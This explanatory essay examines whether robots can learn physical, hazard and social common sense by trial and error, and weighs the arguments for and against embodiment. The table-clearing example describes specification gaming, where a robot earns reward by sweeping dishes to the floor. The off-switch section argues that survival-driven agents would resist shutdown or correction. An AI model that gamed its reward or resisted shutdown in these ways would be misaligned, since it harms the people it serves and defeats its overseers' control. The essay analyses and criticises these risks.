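# Can AI Safely Learn Common Sense by Physical Trial and Error?

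## Physical trial-and-error learning and what common sense covers

In trial-and-error learning, which computer scientists call reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a score called a reward, and comes to prefer actions that score well. The learning is physical when the system is a robot whose actions move real objects. Common sense is the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing, such as that water runs downhill, that knives cut, and that a coat on a chair means the seat is taken. Most AI models learn what common sense they have from text, images and video. Embodied AI, which senses and acts through a real or simulated body, could also learn it from the effects of its own actions, such as water spilling when a robot knocks over a glass.

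Researchers disagree about whether AI can learn common sense by physical trial and error, and whether it can do so safely. The question hardly comes up for most robots now in use, because they still do one repetitive job, such as painting cars. In *What “Safe Robot” Means*, Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) count around 5 million industrial robots in use. But they also cite a projection that about 82,000 humanoid robots will ship in 2026, up from roughly 2,500 in 2024. Developers want humanoid robots to work in homes and hospitals, and nobody can write down in advance everything a robot would need to know there.

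### Learning to clear a table

A robot with two arms and a camera might be asked to clear a table after dinner. The table holds some plates, a tall glass of water, a steak knife, and a half-eaten meal whose owner has gone to answer the phone. At each moment, the robot's observation consists of the camera images and the positions of its joints. Its actions are small movements of the arms and grippers. Its policy is the learned rule that selects an action based on the observation. *π*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) writes the policy as $\pi(a \mid o)$, the probability of taking action $a$ given observation $o$.

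The engineer also has to choose a reward. Suppose the robot loses one point for every second that anything remains on the table. The sum of the rewards over one attempt is the return, so a robot that needs four minutes earns −240. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]$$

The formula takes an average because no two dinners leave the same table, and because a grip that held yesterday may slip today.

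No one can tell from a total of −240 which of several hundred movements wasted the time. Many methods therefore train a second function, the value function, to estimate the return still to come from the present moment. They then compare the result of each action with that estimate, and the difference is the action's advantage. Suppose the robot is expected to need 90 more seconds, a value of −90. It stacks two plates, which takes 5 seconds and leaves an estimated 70 seconds of work. The advantage is −5 − 70 + 90 = +15, so training makes stacking more likely. If the stack had slid apart and left 120 seconds of work, the advantage would have been −5 − 120 + 90 = −35, and training would have made stacking less likely.

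The robot can't do any of this arithmetic until it has stacked plates at least once. If it always took the action with the best record so far, it would carry plates one at a time forever, since it would have no record of anything else. It has to try actions whose results it doesn't know, and some of them will break plates. Safe exploration means doing this without causing unacceptable harm while learning. This is hard enough that *BEE* (2026), a method for improving robots through practice, is based on the premise that free exploration costs far too much on real machines and that people must step in with corrections.

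The main alternative is imitation, in which people show the robot what to do and it is trained to copy them. This avoids most of the breakage, but Amin and colleagues point out that small errors compound when a robot merely imitates, and that the robot can at best match its demonstrators. Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, adds that imitation is purely observational, so nothing in it forces a model to learn what causes what. If the demonstrators always emptied a glass before lifting it, a robot that copied them couldn't tell whether the emptying prevented a spill or was just a habit, whereas a robot that sometimes lifted the glass full would find out.

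### Three kinds of common sense

Physical common sense is everyday knowledge of how objects, materials and bodies behave. For example, a tall glass slides when pushed near its base but tips when pushed near its rim. An upright glass with base radius $r$ on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$ tips when pushed above a height of $r/\mu$, which is 10 centimetres if the base is 6 centimetres across and $\mu$ is 0.3. A robot would not need the formula, because a few dozen pushes of a plastic glass would show the pattern. Each push has an immediate result and does almost no damage, so if trial and error can teach any common sense, it should be able to teach this kind.

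Handling the steak knife safely requires hazard knowledge, everyday knowledge of what can injure, break or poison, including events too rare or too harmful to try out. A metal gripper can close on the blade without being damaged. The robot might stand the knife point-up in the dishwasher basket every evening for a year and get a good return each time, until someone reaches in without looking and is hurt. To learn the danger by trial and error, the robot would need at least one such injury, and probably more, because a single accident seldom makes its cause clear. People mostly learn about knives, bleach and mains electricity from warnings rather than from injuries.

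Social common sense is everyday knowledge of what people want, expect and forbid without saying so. A half-eaten meal that someone plans to finish may look and weigh the same as scraps on the next plate, so lifting, pushing or weighing the plates won't show which one to throw away. The clues are a napkin left on the chair, a voice in the hall, and what this household usually does. An AI can learn this through practice only from people's reactions, for instance when the diner comes back and complains. The difficulty comes up in ordinary housework. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), a project that puts general-purpose AI models in charge of a humanoid robot, describes cleaning a kitchen as partly a matter of deciding what to keep and what to throw away.

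The boundaries are not sharp, since handing the knife to a guest handle first takes some of each kind. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World*, divide robot safety into action safety (is the movement physically feasible and within set limits?), decision safety (does the act suit its meaning and context?) and human-centred safety. Under this division, the upturned knife and the discarded dinner could both count as failures of decision safety. But they differ greatly for trial-and-error learning, because a robot can learn from being scolded for throwing away a dinner, while nobody should let it learn about knives by making mistakes.

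### Grounding and specification failure

Grounding is the link between a system's words or internal states and the things in the world they are about. A language model can correctly write that a full glass spills when it tilts. The robot at the table also has to connect the word "full" with this glass's water line in the camera image, its extra weight in the gripper, and the slower movement that keeps the water in. The symbol grounding problem is the old puzzle of how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. In practice, grounding comes in degrees. A model trained on captioned photographs has some link between "glass" and how glasses look, and people who favour embodied learning think that handling glasses would add to it.

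Well-grounded words do not guarantee sensible behaviour. A specification failure occurs when a system satisfies the literal terms of its reward or instructions but does not do what the people who wrote them meant. The reward above, minus one point for each second that anything remains on the table, can cause one. Carrying everything to the sink takes four minutes and earns −240, while sweeping an arm across the table takes ten seconds and earns −10. The reward covers only the tabletop, so smashed crockery on the floor does not lower the score, and training will favour the sweep once the robot has tried it. Further practice makes the sweep faster, whereas it tends to cure clumsiness, because a robot that fumbles a plate back onto the table loses time and gets a lower return.

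The engineer can patch the reward, for example by subtracting 500 points for each breakage. The robot may then pile everything on the chairs, including the half-eaten meal. Adding a rule that dishes go in the sink would keep them off the chairs, but the robot would also put the absent diner's plate in the sink. With each patch, the engineer spells out something that any guest would have understood from "could you clear the table?", and there is always more to spell out. Amin and colleagues instead have people label the outcome of every trial, and the label determines the reward. A person would certainly label the sweep a failure, but might miss a hairline crack in the glass, and the robot would then get full reward for an attempt that cracked it.

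### How a present-day robot is put together

Many current robots use two models. An embodied reasoning model interprets the scene and plans the steps of a task, leaving the movements to another model or to ready-made commands. A vision-language-action model (VLA) turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. Google DeepMind makes both. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes how the reasoning model talks with people, plans the task and tracks its progress while the VLA controls the body. The company's newest VLA, described in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026), followed in November. The reasoning model takes in text, images, video and sound but produces only text (Google DeepMind, *Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026), so if asked to clear the table, it might write "put the tall glass in the sink". The VLA receives that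 sentence along with new images and the robot's joint readings, and returns numbers. In RT-2, the 2023 model for which Google coined the term VLA, those numbers set the gripper's target position and angle and how far it should open (Lee, *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, 2026). The arm moved a few inches, the camera took a new picture, and the cycle began again, perhaps dozens of times for one task. Below the VLA, simpler controllers manage balance, force and collisions. Some designs have no VLA. In the robot that Huh and colleagues built, a general-purpose model calls ready-made skills such as picking up an object or opening a drawer.

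These parts learn in different ways. The reasoning model gets most of its knowledge without acting, since Google DeepMind trained it on the data behind its general model Gemini 3.5 and on extra datasets of embodied reasoning tasks. A VLA usually starts from a model that has already learned from images and text, and then learns from human demonstrations. For RT-2, workers steered 13 robots by remote control through more than 130,000 kitchen tasks over 17 months. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (2025), a review of the field, reports that most VLAs learn by supervised training on recorded images, instructions and actions. Some also learn from practice. Amin and colleagues, at the company Physical Intelligence, begin with tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then let the robot attempt a task while people label the results and sometimes take over the controls to correct a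 mistake. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a later model from the same company that also trains on robots' own attempts, including failures, with labels for quality and mistakes so that it does not simply copy the bad ones. Simulation is most useful for the low-level controllers, because engineers commonly train walking and balance there, where a fall does no damage. Higher-level models are starting to use it too. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a general-purpose model that builds a simulated copy of a pedal bin to practise on while it learns to work the real one.

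### Three claims that are easy to confuse

A robot built this way learns most of what it knows about the knife and the half-eaten meal from text, pictures and demonstrations, before it begins to practice. The dispute is over what practice adds, and the comparison with children is misleading here. A child who touches a hot stove learns that stoves burn, suffers only a sore finger, and is careful afterwards. This seemingly single lesson supports three separate claims about AI.

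The knowledge claim is that acting in the physical world and seeing what happens teaches an AI common sense that it would not learn, or not as well, from text, images and video. The safe-learning claim is that an AI can learn this way without causing unacceptable harm. The goals claim is that physical learning leaves the AI pursuing something closer to what people meant. The child fits all three claims partly because children already dislike being burnt, an aversion that a robot lacks unless its training supplies it.

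Suppose only the knowledge claim is true. The robot breaks forty glasses and scalds a guest while practising, and gets a better feel for glass than it could have from any amount of video. But its reward still depends only on how quickly it empties the table, so it uses this knowledge to sweep everything off skilfully with its arm.

Suppose instead that only the safe-learning claim is true. The robot practises with plastic cups and padded arms. A separate component called a safety filter checks each proposed action and changes or blocks any that would break a stated limit, so it stops every movement that is too fast. Nothing breaks and nobody gets hurt. But the robot learns nothing it had not already learned from video, and it is still rewarded more for an empty table than for a finished meal.

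The goals claim is the hardest to picture on its own, because learning that diners object to losing half-eaten meals sounds like a gain in knowledge. But a robot could already know this from its reading and give it no weight when choosing what to do. Suppose the robot then practises among people whose complaints lower its reward, and it starts to give the fact weight and leave half-eaten meals alone. Its goals have improved, but the other two claims are false, because it learned no new fact about plates or people and spilled hot soup on several people while practising.

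Although one claim can be true without the others, in practice each affects the others. A robot that can predict when a glass will tip can use that prediction to avoid tipping it, so knowledge gained early can make later practice safer. Reliability also matters. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day still makes 100 mistakes a day, and a robot that is still learning will usually do worse. More knowledge also doesn't necessarily make a robot safer. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, consider the safety effects of embodiment largely unknown. They think it may speed up the learning of general cognitive abilities and may also make it much harder to shut a system off, confine it for testing, or roll it back to an earlier state.

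## The case that AI needs a body to understand and to care

Researchers who think AI needs a body make two main arguments. Some make the strongest form of the knowledge claim, that a system cannot understand words, however many it reads, until it has interacted with the things they name. Others make a version of the goals claim, that a system with nothing to lose has no reason of its own to care what happens to anyone. This second argument is newer and more speculative.

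### A dictionary and an octopus

In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad asked readers to imagine learning Chinese from nothing but a Chinese dictionary. Each entry explains an unfamiliar word with other unfamiliar words, and looking those up leads only to more. Harnad compared this to a merry-go-round, as *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) recalls. His argument assumes that a computer that works on symbols handles them by their shape alone, as the dictionary's reader must, and that symbols can't all get their meaning from other symbols. People who read the computer's output can supply a meaning, but as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains the argument, the symbols then mean no more to the computer than the words in a book mean to the book.

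*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) also describes Harnad's proposal for how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. The senses first produce analogue copies of objects, which are enough to tell two objects apart. Learning then reduces the copies to the features that mark out a category, such as those that horses share. The names of these categories are the elementary symbols, and combining them gives the rest of language. In Harnad's example, someone who can already recognise horses and stripes can learn from words alone that a zebra is a striped horse, and will then recognise one on sight.

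This solution requires senses and practice in sorting things, but it is less clear that it requires hands. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) also points out that Harnad was criticising symbolic AI, which manipulates explicit symbols by rule, and that he hoped to solve the problem by combining symbolic AI with neural networks.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020). In their thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns which signals tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and answers one islander in the other's place. It handles small talk well, but then the islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus has never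 connected "bear" or "stick" with anything, so it can't work out a useful answer.

Bender and Koller's argument rests partly on definitions. They define form as the marks or signals that a system can observe, and meaning as the relation between those forms and what a speaker intends to get across, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained on form alone sees only one side of this relation, so it can't learn it. But this doesn't show that AI needs a body. The octopus in their example has a body it can use to try things out, but it lacks a link between the signals and life on the islands. Bender and Koller allow that data pairing words with things could supply some of that link.

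### Acting before reasoning

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, based his argument for bodies on robots and evolution rather than language. *Intelligence without Representation* (1991) describes robots that kept no internal model of the world. One layer of simple control steered the robot away from obstacles, a second made it wander, and a third sent it towards places it could see in the distance. Each layer connected sensors to motors almost directly. When the robot needed to know where something was, it looked again, using the world as its own model. Brooks also noted that evolution took billions of years to produce animals that perceive and move well, but far less time after that to produce language and reasoning. He inferred that perceiving and moving were the hard part, and that reasoning would be fairly simple once a machine could do them.

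Brooks was right that getting around in the world is hard for machines. *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) notes that GPT-4 did very well on the American bar exam, while billions of people who have never sat it move around, eat and find shelter every day, which is still hard for robots. But language models learned to reason without first learning to move. Brooks's robots are also weak evidence for learning by trial and error, because the engineers did most of the trial and error themselves, running each layer of the control system in real rooms and fixing what went wrong before adding the next.

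Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) argue more fully in *Experience Grounds Language* that understanding requires action. They rank learners by how much of the world each can access, from small collections of text to the internet, then sights and sounds, then embodiment, and finally life among other people. They assume that people don't write down what they expect everyone to have seen, and that a learner that only watches can't test its guesses by intervening. For example, they ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A model trained on internet text may know that oranges and baseballs both roll. With video, it may also notice that an orange is softer. A learner that has handled all three would know that the orange and the baseball are similar in weight and texture, and that the orange and the banana both have a peel and can be eaten.

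Bisk and colleagues predicted that even a model trained on endless video would probably fail to say whether a ceramic or a paper plate makes a better frisbee, because it had never thrown anything. Chatbots now give sensible answers to such questions, so the prediction was wrong. An argument from Tan and Jaiswal suggests a way to defend the view that understanding needs a body. They argue that any explanation of which bananas are ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that colour without getting ill. Likewise, a chatbot's answer about plates would depend on people who had thrown things. This is probably true, but it shows only that somebody needed a body to gain the knowledge, not that the chatbot needs one too.

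Bisk and colleagues also say that nobody can learn language from a television. They support this mostly by defining a learner as not embodied if someone could list all its possible actions and their consequences. We can't tell from this definition how much a learner would miss by only watching.

Tan and Jaiswal are more convincing about testing. Someone who asks a model in text whether a dropped glass will break usually leaves out whether the glass is shatterproof and whether it will land on a bed. A robot in a house has to notice these things for itself. Tan and Jaiswal therefore think most careful researchers will want to see an AI control a robot successfully for a long time, in uncontrolled surroundings, before they credit it with general intelligence. That is a good reason to use a body to test for common sense, even if an AI could acquire it without one.

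### Something to lose

Josh Bongard, a computer scientist at the University of Vermont, told FARSIGHT, a magazine about the future, that an agent won't understand cause and effect very well unless it pushes against the world and the world pushes back. He also called AI without a body unsafe because it has no "skin in the game".

Kingson Man and the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio had already worked out a biological version of this idea in *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (2019). Homeostasis is the process by which a living body keeps conditions such as temperature, water and blood sugar within the limits it needs to survive. Man and Damasio see feelings as the mind's sense of how well this is going, and as the reason that anything matters to an animal. They proposed, but did not build, robots made of soft materials and fitted with sensors, which could detect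 a tear or a strain as a threat to a body they had to maintain. Such a robot would have a goal of its own, to keep itself going, and could judge its other actions by whether they helped.

In *A Call for Embodied AI*, Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue that language models make things up, and are hard to align with what people want, because they do not care about what is true. In their view, an agent that prioritized its own survival and its ties with people would learn why truth is valuable. It would need perception, action, memory and learning, but not necessarily arms or legs. Their definition of embodiment is broad enough to include a network router that senses traffic and adapts to it.

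Paolo and colleagues also say that the systems that recommend posts on social media are closer to embodiment than chatbots are, since these systems learn almost entirely from interacting with users and stay in use only if they hold people's attention. They think such systems therefore have more natural opportunities for alignment with human values, though they admit that the systems can encourage addiction. But a recommender that has to hold attention learns what keeps people scrolling, which can be false or bad for them. Paolo and colleagues add that adjusting an agent's goals is simpler than cleaning up a language model's training data. But the table-clearing robot had a very simple goal and still broke the plates. Paolo and colleagues do accept that embodied agents would need oversight.

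### Agents that can die

Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) give the most precise description of a vulnerable machine in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They take two conditions from the philosopher Martin Heidegger. "Being-in-the-world" means that the agent's sensors, motors and policy are part of the environment, so events in the environment can change them. "Being-towards-death" means that the agent drifts towards terminal states, from which it can never act again, unless it works to prevent this. In ordinary simulated training, the simulator resets after a failure so the agent can try again, but under these conditions there is no reset.

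They expect an agent in this position to seek empowerment, which is roughly the amount of influence its actions have over what happens next. The standard mathematical definition is

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Empowerment is the most information that the agent's choice of action $A$ can carry about the later state $S'$, starting from state $s$. A robot that can reliably bring about any one of eight outcomes has an empowerment of $\log_2 8 = 3$ bits. If it breaks an arm and can bring about only four, it has 2 bits. If its battery is flat, every action has the same result and its empowerment is zero.

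The argument from empowerment to care starts with an agent that wants to keep its options open for a long time. It needs a good model of what causes what, including how other agents behave, because they can give it options or take them away. If the agents depend on one another enough, each protects its own options by keeping the others able to act. Christov-Moore and colleagues also think the boundary of the self is flexible. No agent controls its own body perfectly, so it may come to treat a reliable partner as part of what it is trying to preserve.

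They propose to study this first in simulation. The agent would have an energy store that its actions deplete. When energy ran low, it would see less sharply and push less hard. A damage counter would make its sensors less precise as damage built up. A stress variable would add random noise to its policy, so it explored more when things were going badly. Temperature could slow its other parts, joints could fail, and it could lose memories at random. They report no experiment of their own with such an agent.

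They do cite other researchers' experiments on parts of the idea. In one, agents that used internal body states to choose between policies did better than standard designs, especially in complex environments. In another, an agent gave up some of its freedom of action so that a simulated pet could move more. Its designers had given it no explicit goal of helping, but they had included the pet's states in the agent's representation of its world. The experiment most relevant to care used pairs of agents that each had to keep their internal states balanced to survive. Agents did not help a partner when they could only observe its state, but they did when the designers made the partner's need part of their own drive.

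Suppose a robot's discomfort is the square of its own energy shortfall plus $w$ times the square of its partner's. The robot is 2 units short and its partner is 30 units short. If the robot gives away 10 units, the first term rises from 4 to 144 and the second falls from $900w$ to $400w$. Giving therefore reduces its discomfort only if $500w > 140$, which means $w > 0.28$. If $w$ is 0, the robot will keep its energy however badly off its partner is, unless it expects to need the partner later. The designer sets $w$, and the robot's own energy shortage does not raise it.

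The main objection to the argument about care is that concern for one's own body need not extend to anyone else's. Man and Damasio seem to have recognised this, since they suggested two provisional rules for a well-behaved robot, to feel good and to feel empathy, and the second would be unnecessary if it followed from the first. Christov-Moore and colleagues say that extending the self to include others seems to help care emerge, but in the experiment with pairs of agents, the designers made that extension themselves.

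### Internal embodiment and the moving dots

In April 2026 Akila Kadambi, Damasio and three colleagues published a paper in *Neuron* that makes a similar case about multimodal language models, which handle images as well as text. In an earlier version, *Embodiment in multimodal large language models* (2025), Kadambi, Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues distinguish external embodiment, a system's interaction with the outside world, from internal embodiment, its continuing model of its own internal state. They say AI researchers have worked almost entirely on external embodiment.

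They would give a model or robot variables for internal energy, thermal stress and arousal, which would change over time and affect its rewards. The network would need feedback from its later layers to its earlier ones to keep track of these variables. Its training data would include joint positions, readings from the environment and simulated signals from inside a body. UCLA Health's *AI can describe human experiences but lacks experience in an actual 'body'* instead mentions variables for uncertainty, processing load and confidence. Those don't require a body, since a chatbot on a server already has a processing load and could keep an estimate of its confidence.

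Kadambi and colleagues say that nobody has yet applied internal embodiment, in the biological sense, to these models. They propose testing it by, for example, checking whether an agent keeps its energy and temperature stable and whether it helps another agent in distress. Their evidence so far concerns the perception of human movement, not internal embodiment. In a point-light display, about a dozen dots mark the main joints of an otherwise invisible person, and people readily see a human figure. When shown a still image from such a display, with the figure's limbs extended, Gemini 2.0 described a constellation. Newer models did much better, but turning the image by 20 degrees disrupted every model they tested, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

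*Evaluating point-light biological motion in multimodal large language models* (Kadambi, Iacoboni and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger test, which used 228 recorded actions, such as mopping a floor or shaking hands. For each action, a model saw eight consecutive frames and picked the action or its purpose from three options. Guessing would score 33%. On the recordings of one person, the six models scored between 29% and 46%, and two human participants averaged about 93%.

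The researchers link the failures to the models' lack of bodily experience, but they also give more ordinary explanations. Eight consecutive frames of ordinary video last about a quarter of a second, and the researchers accept that this may not provide enough information. They also say that the models are poor at combining the paths of separate dots. Later versions of Gemini did better on the still image without gaining a body, which supports the ordinary explanations.

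UCLA Health says that even newborns can recognise these displays as human, but the research on newborns shows something more limited. If newborns could do this, the test would hardly show that a body is necessary, because they have almost no experience of using theirs. Lisboa, Basso and colleagues (2022), in *Three Months-Old’ Preferences for Biological Motion Configuration and Its Subsequent Decline*, explain that two-day-old babies look longer at a point-light chicken than at dots that move like a rigid object, and prefer the chicken the right way up. But they show no preference between a coherent walker and the same dots scrambled, and infants perceive the configuration of the whole walking body only at about five months.

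So newborns pass a much easier test than the models failed. They appear to have an inborn preference for the way animals move. Chicks have one too. In *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005) found that chicks hatched in darkness approached animal motion patterns the first time they saw any, even a cat's. This preference can't come from practice at walking. The five-month-olds' results are harder to interpret because, although they can't walk yet either, they have kicked their legs for months and watched many adults walk.

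Better evidence comes from people whose bodies differ. Vannuscorps and Caramazza (2023), in *Effector-specific motor simulation supplements core action recognition processes in adverse conditions*, tested eight people born without upper limbs. In ordinary videos, these eight recognised arm actions, such as playing the guitar, as well as a comparison group of 27 did. In point-light displays, which show a moving body only as dots, they were less accurate as a group on arm actions than on leg actions, though two of them showed no such difficulty. Having made a movement apparently helps people recognise it from very little information, but they can usually recognise movements they have never made.

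Information about bodies may also be enough for an AI. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models* describes a model that had trouble judging a scene from another person's viewpoint. After the researchers trained it with extra inputs giving the positions of that person's shoulders and hips, it correctly answered all the questions where that viewpoint differed from its own. The task differed from naming actions, but the problem was similar, and the researchers fixed it without giving the model a body.

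### Harm to others and the off switch

Kadambi says in McNulty's *Why AI needs a “body” to truly understand the world* (2026) that today's AI has no built-in penalties, whereas living things must keep themselves stable and estimate risks, which limits what they do. That is true, but the need to survive also makes animals steal food and attack intruders, and the actions a vulnerable machine avoids will depend on what can hurt it.

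This is a problem for the robot at the dinner table. Water in its joints could damage it, so it has a reason to keep the tall glass upright. But an upturned knife or a discarded dinner does it no harm, so a robot that cared only about its own body might handle the glass perfectly and still make both mistakes. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect an agent that has experienced irreversible loss to become cautious about drastic actions in general. They give smashing a glass jar as an example of a change that is hard to undo. But they define a terminal state as one that ends the agent's own ability to act, and a robot that has smashed a jar can still do nearly everything it could before.

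Christov-Moore and colleagues would answer that agents depend on one another. A robot that relies on a household for electricity and repairs has a reason to keep the household going. But it has less reason to protect a toddler or a bedridden grandparent than to protect the person who can repair it. One use they have in mind is care of the elderly, and many of the people who most need that care could do little for a robot in return.

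A machine that guards its own survival may also resist being switched off. A robot that has been switched off can't affect anything, so its empowerment is zero. An agent that seeks empowerment will therefore try to avoid situations that lead to being switched off, such as a person walking towards the switch. The homeostatic test that Kadambi and colleagues propose could encourage the same priorities, because it would reward an agent for choosing to rest or find food even when this conflicted with its assigned task.

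Engineers could try to make the robot treat an authorised shutdown like sleep, a pause before it carries on. But the robot would have to believe that someone would switch it on again, which would not always be true, because people also switch robots off to retrain or scrap them. Engineers could instead write an exception into the robot's drives, so that it avoided every terminal state except authorised shutdown. They would then be specifying its goals by hand again, and would have to get the exception right.

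Christov-Moore and colleagues acknowledge that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that a vulnerable one may accept correction more readily because it shares priorities with people. The first claim compares two risks but reduces neither. The second depends on the agent and the people wanting the same thing when someone tries to shut it down, but the agent's drive to persist then gives it a reason to resist.

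## The case that AI can learn common sense without a body

The arguments that AI needs a body mostly rest on the premise that a system must sense the world, or act in it, before it can think about it. Some philosophers reject this premise even for systems that have only read text. The AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks that text leaves out far too much but that a system could learn most of what it needs by watching.

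### Thinking without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2024), the philosopher David Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never been able to sense anything, including its own body, and has no mental images. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described something close to this, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in empty air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, and still knows that he exists. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers goes further and imagines an AI system with no inputs at all that judges that one plus one is two, then proves that there are infinitely many primes. If such a system is possible, thinking does not require sensing.

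Chalmers counts whatever we can coherently imagine as possible unless something rules it out, so he considers what might rule out a pure thinker. It is widely accepted that some human concepts, such as red, are partly sensory. But this would rule out a pure thinker only if it held for every concept, including the concept of two, and for every possible mind, not just human ones. Chalmers finds the same gap in arguments that thought depends on the body or on action, a claim he considers plausible for some thoughts but not for all. He admits that his case is far from conclusive, because someone might still discover that all thinking has a hidden ingredient that depends on the senses.

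A being that thought only about numbers couldn't help with the dinner table, so Chalmers adds language. His "pure thinker/talker" can read and write but has no other contact with the world. It could acquire the concept of water from what people write, because water is part of what causes them to write the word. But it would not fully grasp the concepts of red, painful, loud, walking or dancing, or, arguably, space.

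Those limits apply to much of physical common sense. A robot judging whether a plate will fit between two glasses relies on a concept of space that a system that only thinks and talks might have only in mathematical form. The limits affect knowledge of hazards less, since people learn most of it from warnings.

Chalmers also argues that the format of information matters less than its content. Anyone can write out an image file as text, so a powerful enough language model that received all its images in this form should answer questions as well as a model that takes in images directly. If so, a text-only model is limited by whatever people have left out of the text. Chalmers is rebutting one argument that today's language models can't think, and he doesn't claim that they do.

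### What connects a word to a glass

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, the philosophers Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière separate five things researchers call grounding. Sensorimotor grounding links the word "glass" to the sight of a glass and the feel of lifting one. Relational grounding links it to other words, such as "drink" and "fragile". Two speakers achieve communicative grounding when they agree on what they mean by the word. Epistemic grounding links the word to stored information, such as a database entry. Referential grounding links the word, or the internal state behind it, to actual glasses. Mollo and Millière think only referential grounding solves Harnad's symbol grounding problem, because the other four connect representations to each other without establishing what any of them is about.

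Mollo and Millière use a thought experiment to argue that rich sensory links are not enough. In it, a brain implant called the sensorigraph records everything a person senses and every movement they make from birth. A neural network trains on the recordings of millions of people by predicting the next few seconds from what came before. Its representation of "glass" would be linked to how glasses look, feel and clink. But like a language model, the network would have learned entirely from a record of other people's dealings with the world. Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings would contain far more information about the world than text does, but see this as a difference of degree.

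They argue that referential grounding depends on two conditions. The first is a causal connection, direct or indirect, through which a state carries information about a thing, as smoke carries information about fire. A language model has an indirect connection to glasses, because glasses affect people and people write about glasses. Most people's connection to enriched uranium is also indirect. They have never been near any, but they can still refer to it when they talk.

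The second condition is that past learning has given the state the function of matching the world, so that a mismatch counts as an error. Learning to predict the next word does not obviously meet this condition, because the only error is a wrong word. But developers usually train chatbots further on human feedback. People rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and a second model learns to predict the rankings. The language model then learns by trial and error to give answers that score well, trying out sentences instead of movements. An answer that misdescribes the world therefore fails at something the model was trained to do.

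Mollo and Millière conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding. They give SayCan, a robot system from 2022, as an example of a body that doesn't help. Its language model broke requests such as "bring me an apple" into steps for the robot to carry out, but nobody trained the language model on whether the steps worked. Adding the robot therefore didn't connect the model's words to apples any better than before.

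*Meaning and understanding in large language models* questions the value of referential grounding if it isn't evidence of understanding. Mollo and Millière leave understanding aside and say that a state can refer to something even if it often misrepresents it. For example, a model's word "glass" could refer to glasses even if the model wrongly predicted that they bounce. Their argument therefore removes an objection in principle to learning from text, but it doesn't show how much common sense a model could learn that way.

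### LeCun's case for watching

LeCun thinks text contains much too little. Dina (2026), in *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, reports that he left Meta to build world models, which predict what will follow from an action, and that he considers large language models a dead end. The latest account of his view, Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026), repeats a calculation he often uses. Nearly all the public text on the internet comes to 20 or 30 trillion tokens, which are roughly words, at about 3 bytes each. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, while the optic nerves carried about 2 megabytes per second to the brain:

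$$\text{text: } 3\times10^{13} \times 3 \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

$$\text{sight: } 16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2\times10^{6} \approx 10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

Each total is about 100 terabytes, so a small child has already seen as much raw data as the largest language models are trained on. But the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn. A baby staring at the ceiling also receives 2 megabytes per second, and nearly all of it repeats the moment before. People born blind receive none of this visual data and still have common sense. LeCun argues more convincingly that text covers a narrow, abstract part of what people know, so a model trained only on text lacks a solid intuition for physics, causes and space.

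LeCun thinks that much of this intuition comes from watching. In a September 2026 conference talk, published in Chinese in Leiphone's *Yann LeCun 万字演讲*, he said that babies under three months old are learning even though they can barely affect the world, since they can wave their arms but hardly grasp anything. He was answering some psychologists who insist that babies are always interacting with the world. In their early months, babies learn, for example, that an object still exists when something hides it.

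But LeCun also said that babies take about nine months to understand that unsupported objects fall. By then most of them have been picking things up and dropping them for months, so their understanding of gravity could come from acting as well as watching. His examples of fast learning have the same problem. A ten-year-old can clear a table and use a dishwasher with almost no teaching, and a 17-year-old can learn to drive in about 20 hours. In *World Models*, LeCun (2026) asks why AI agents instead need enormous numbers of examples or massive simulation. The children may learn faster because of what they have seen, but they have also been using their hands for years.

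LeCun still wants some role for action. V-JEPA 2, a model of the type he favours, learned from internet video and a small amount of robot data, according to the summary quoted in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*. Models of this type predict a more abstract description of a scene rather than every pixel, leaving out details that can't be predicted, such as who is about to walk into the camera's view. A robot can use such a model to compare possible actions before it moves.

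In *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026) contrast this kind of planning with blind trial and error, which often takes a great many attempts even for simple tasks. If they are right, a robot that watched first would break fewer glasses when it began to practise.

### The problem of hidden causes

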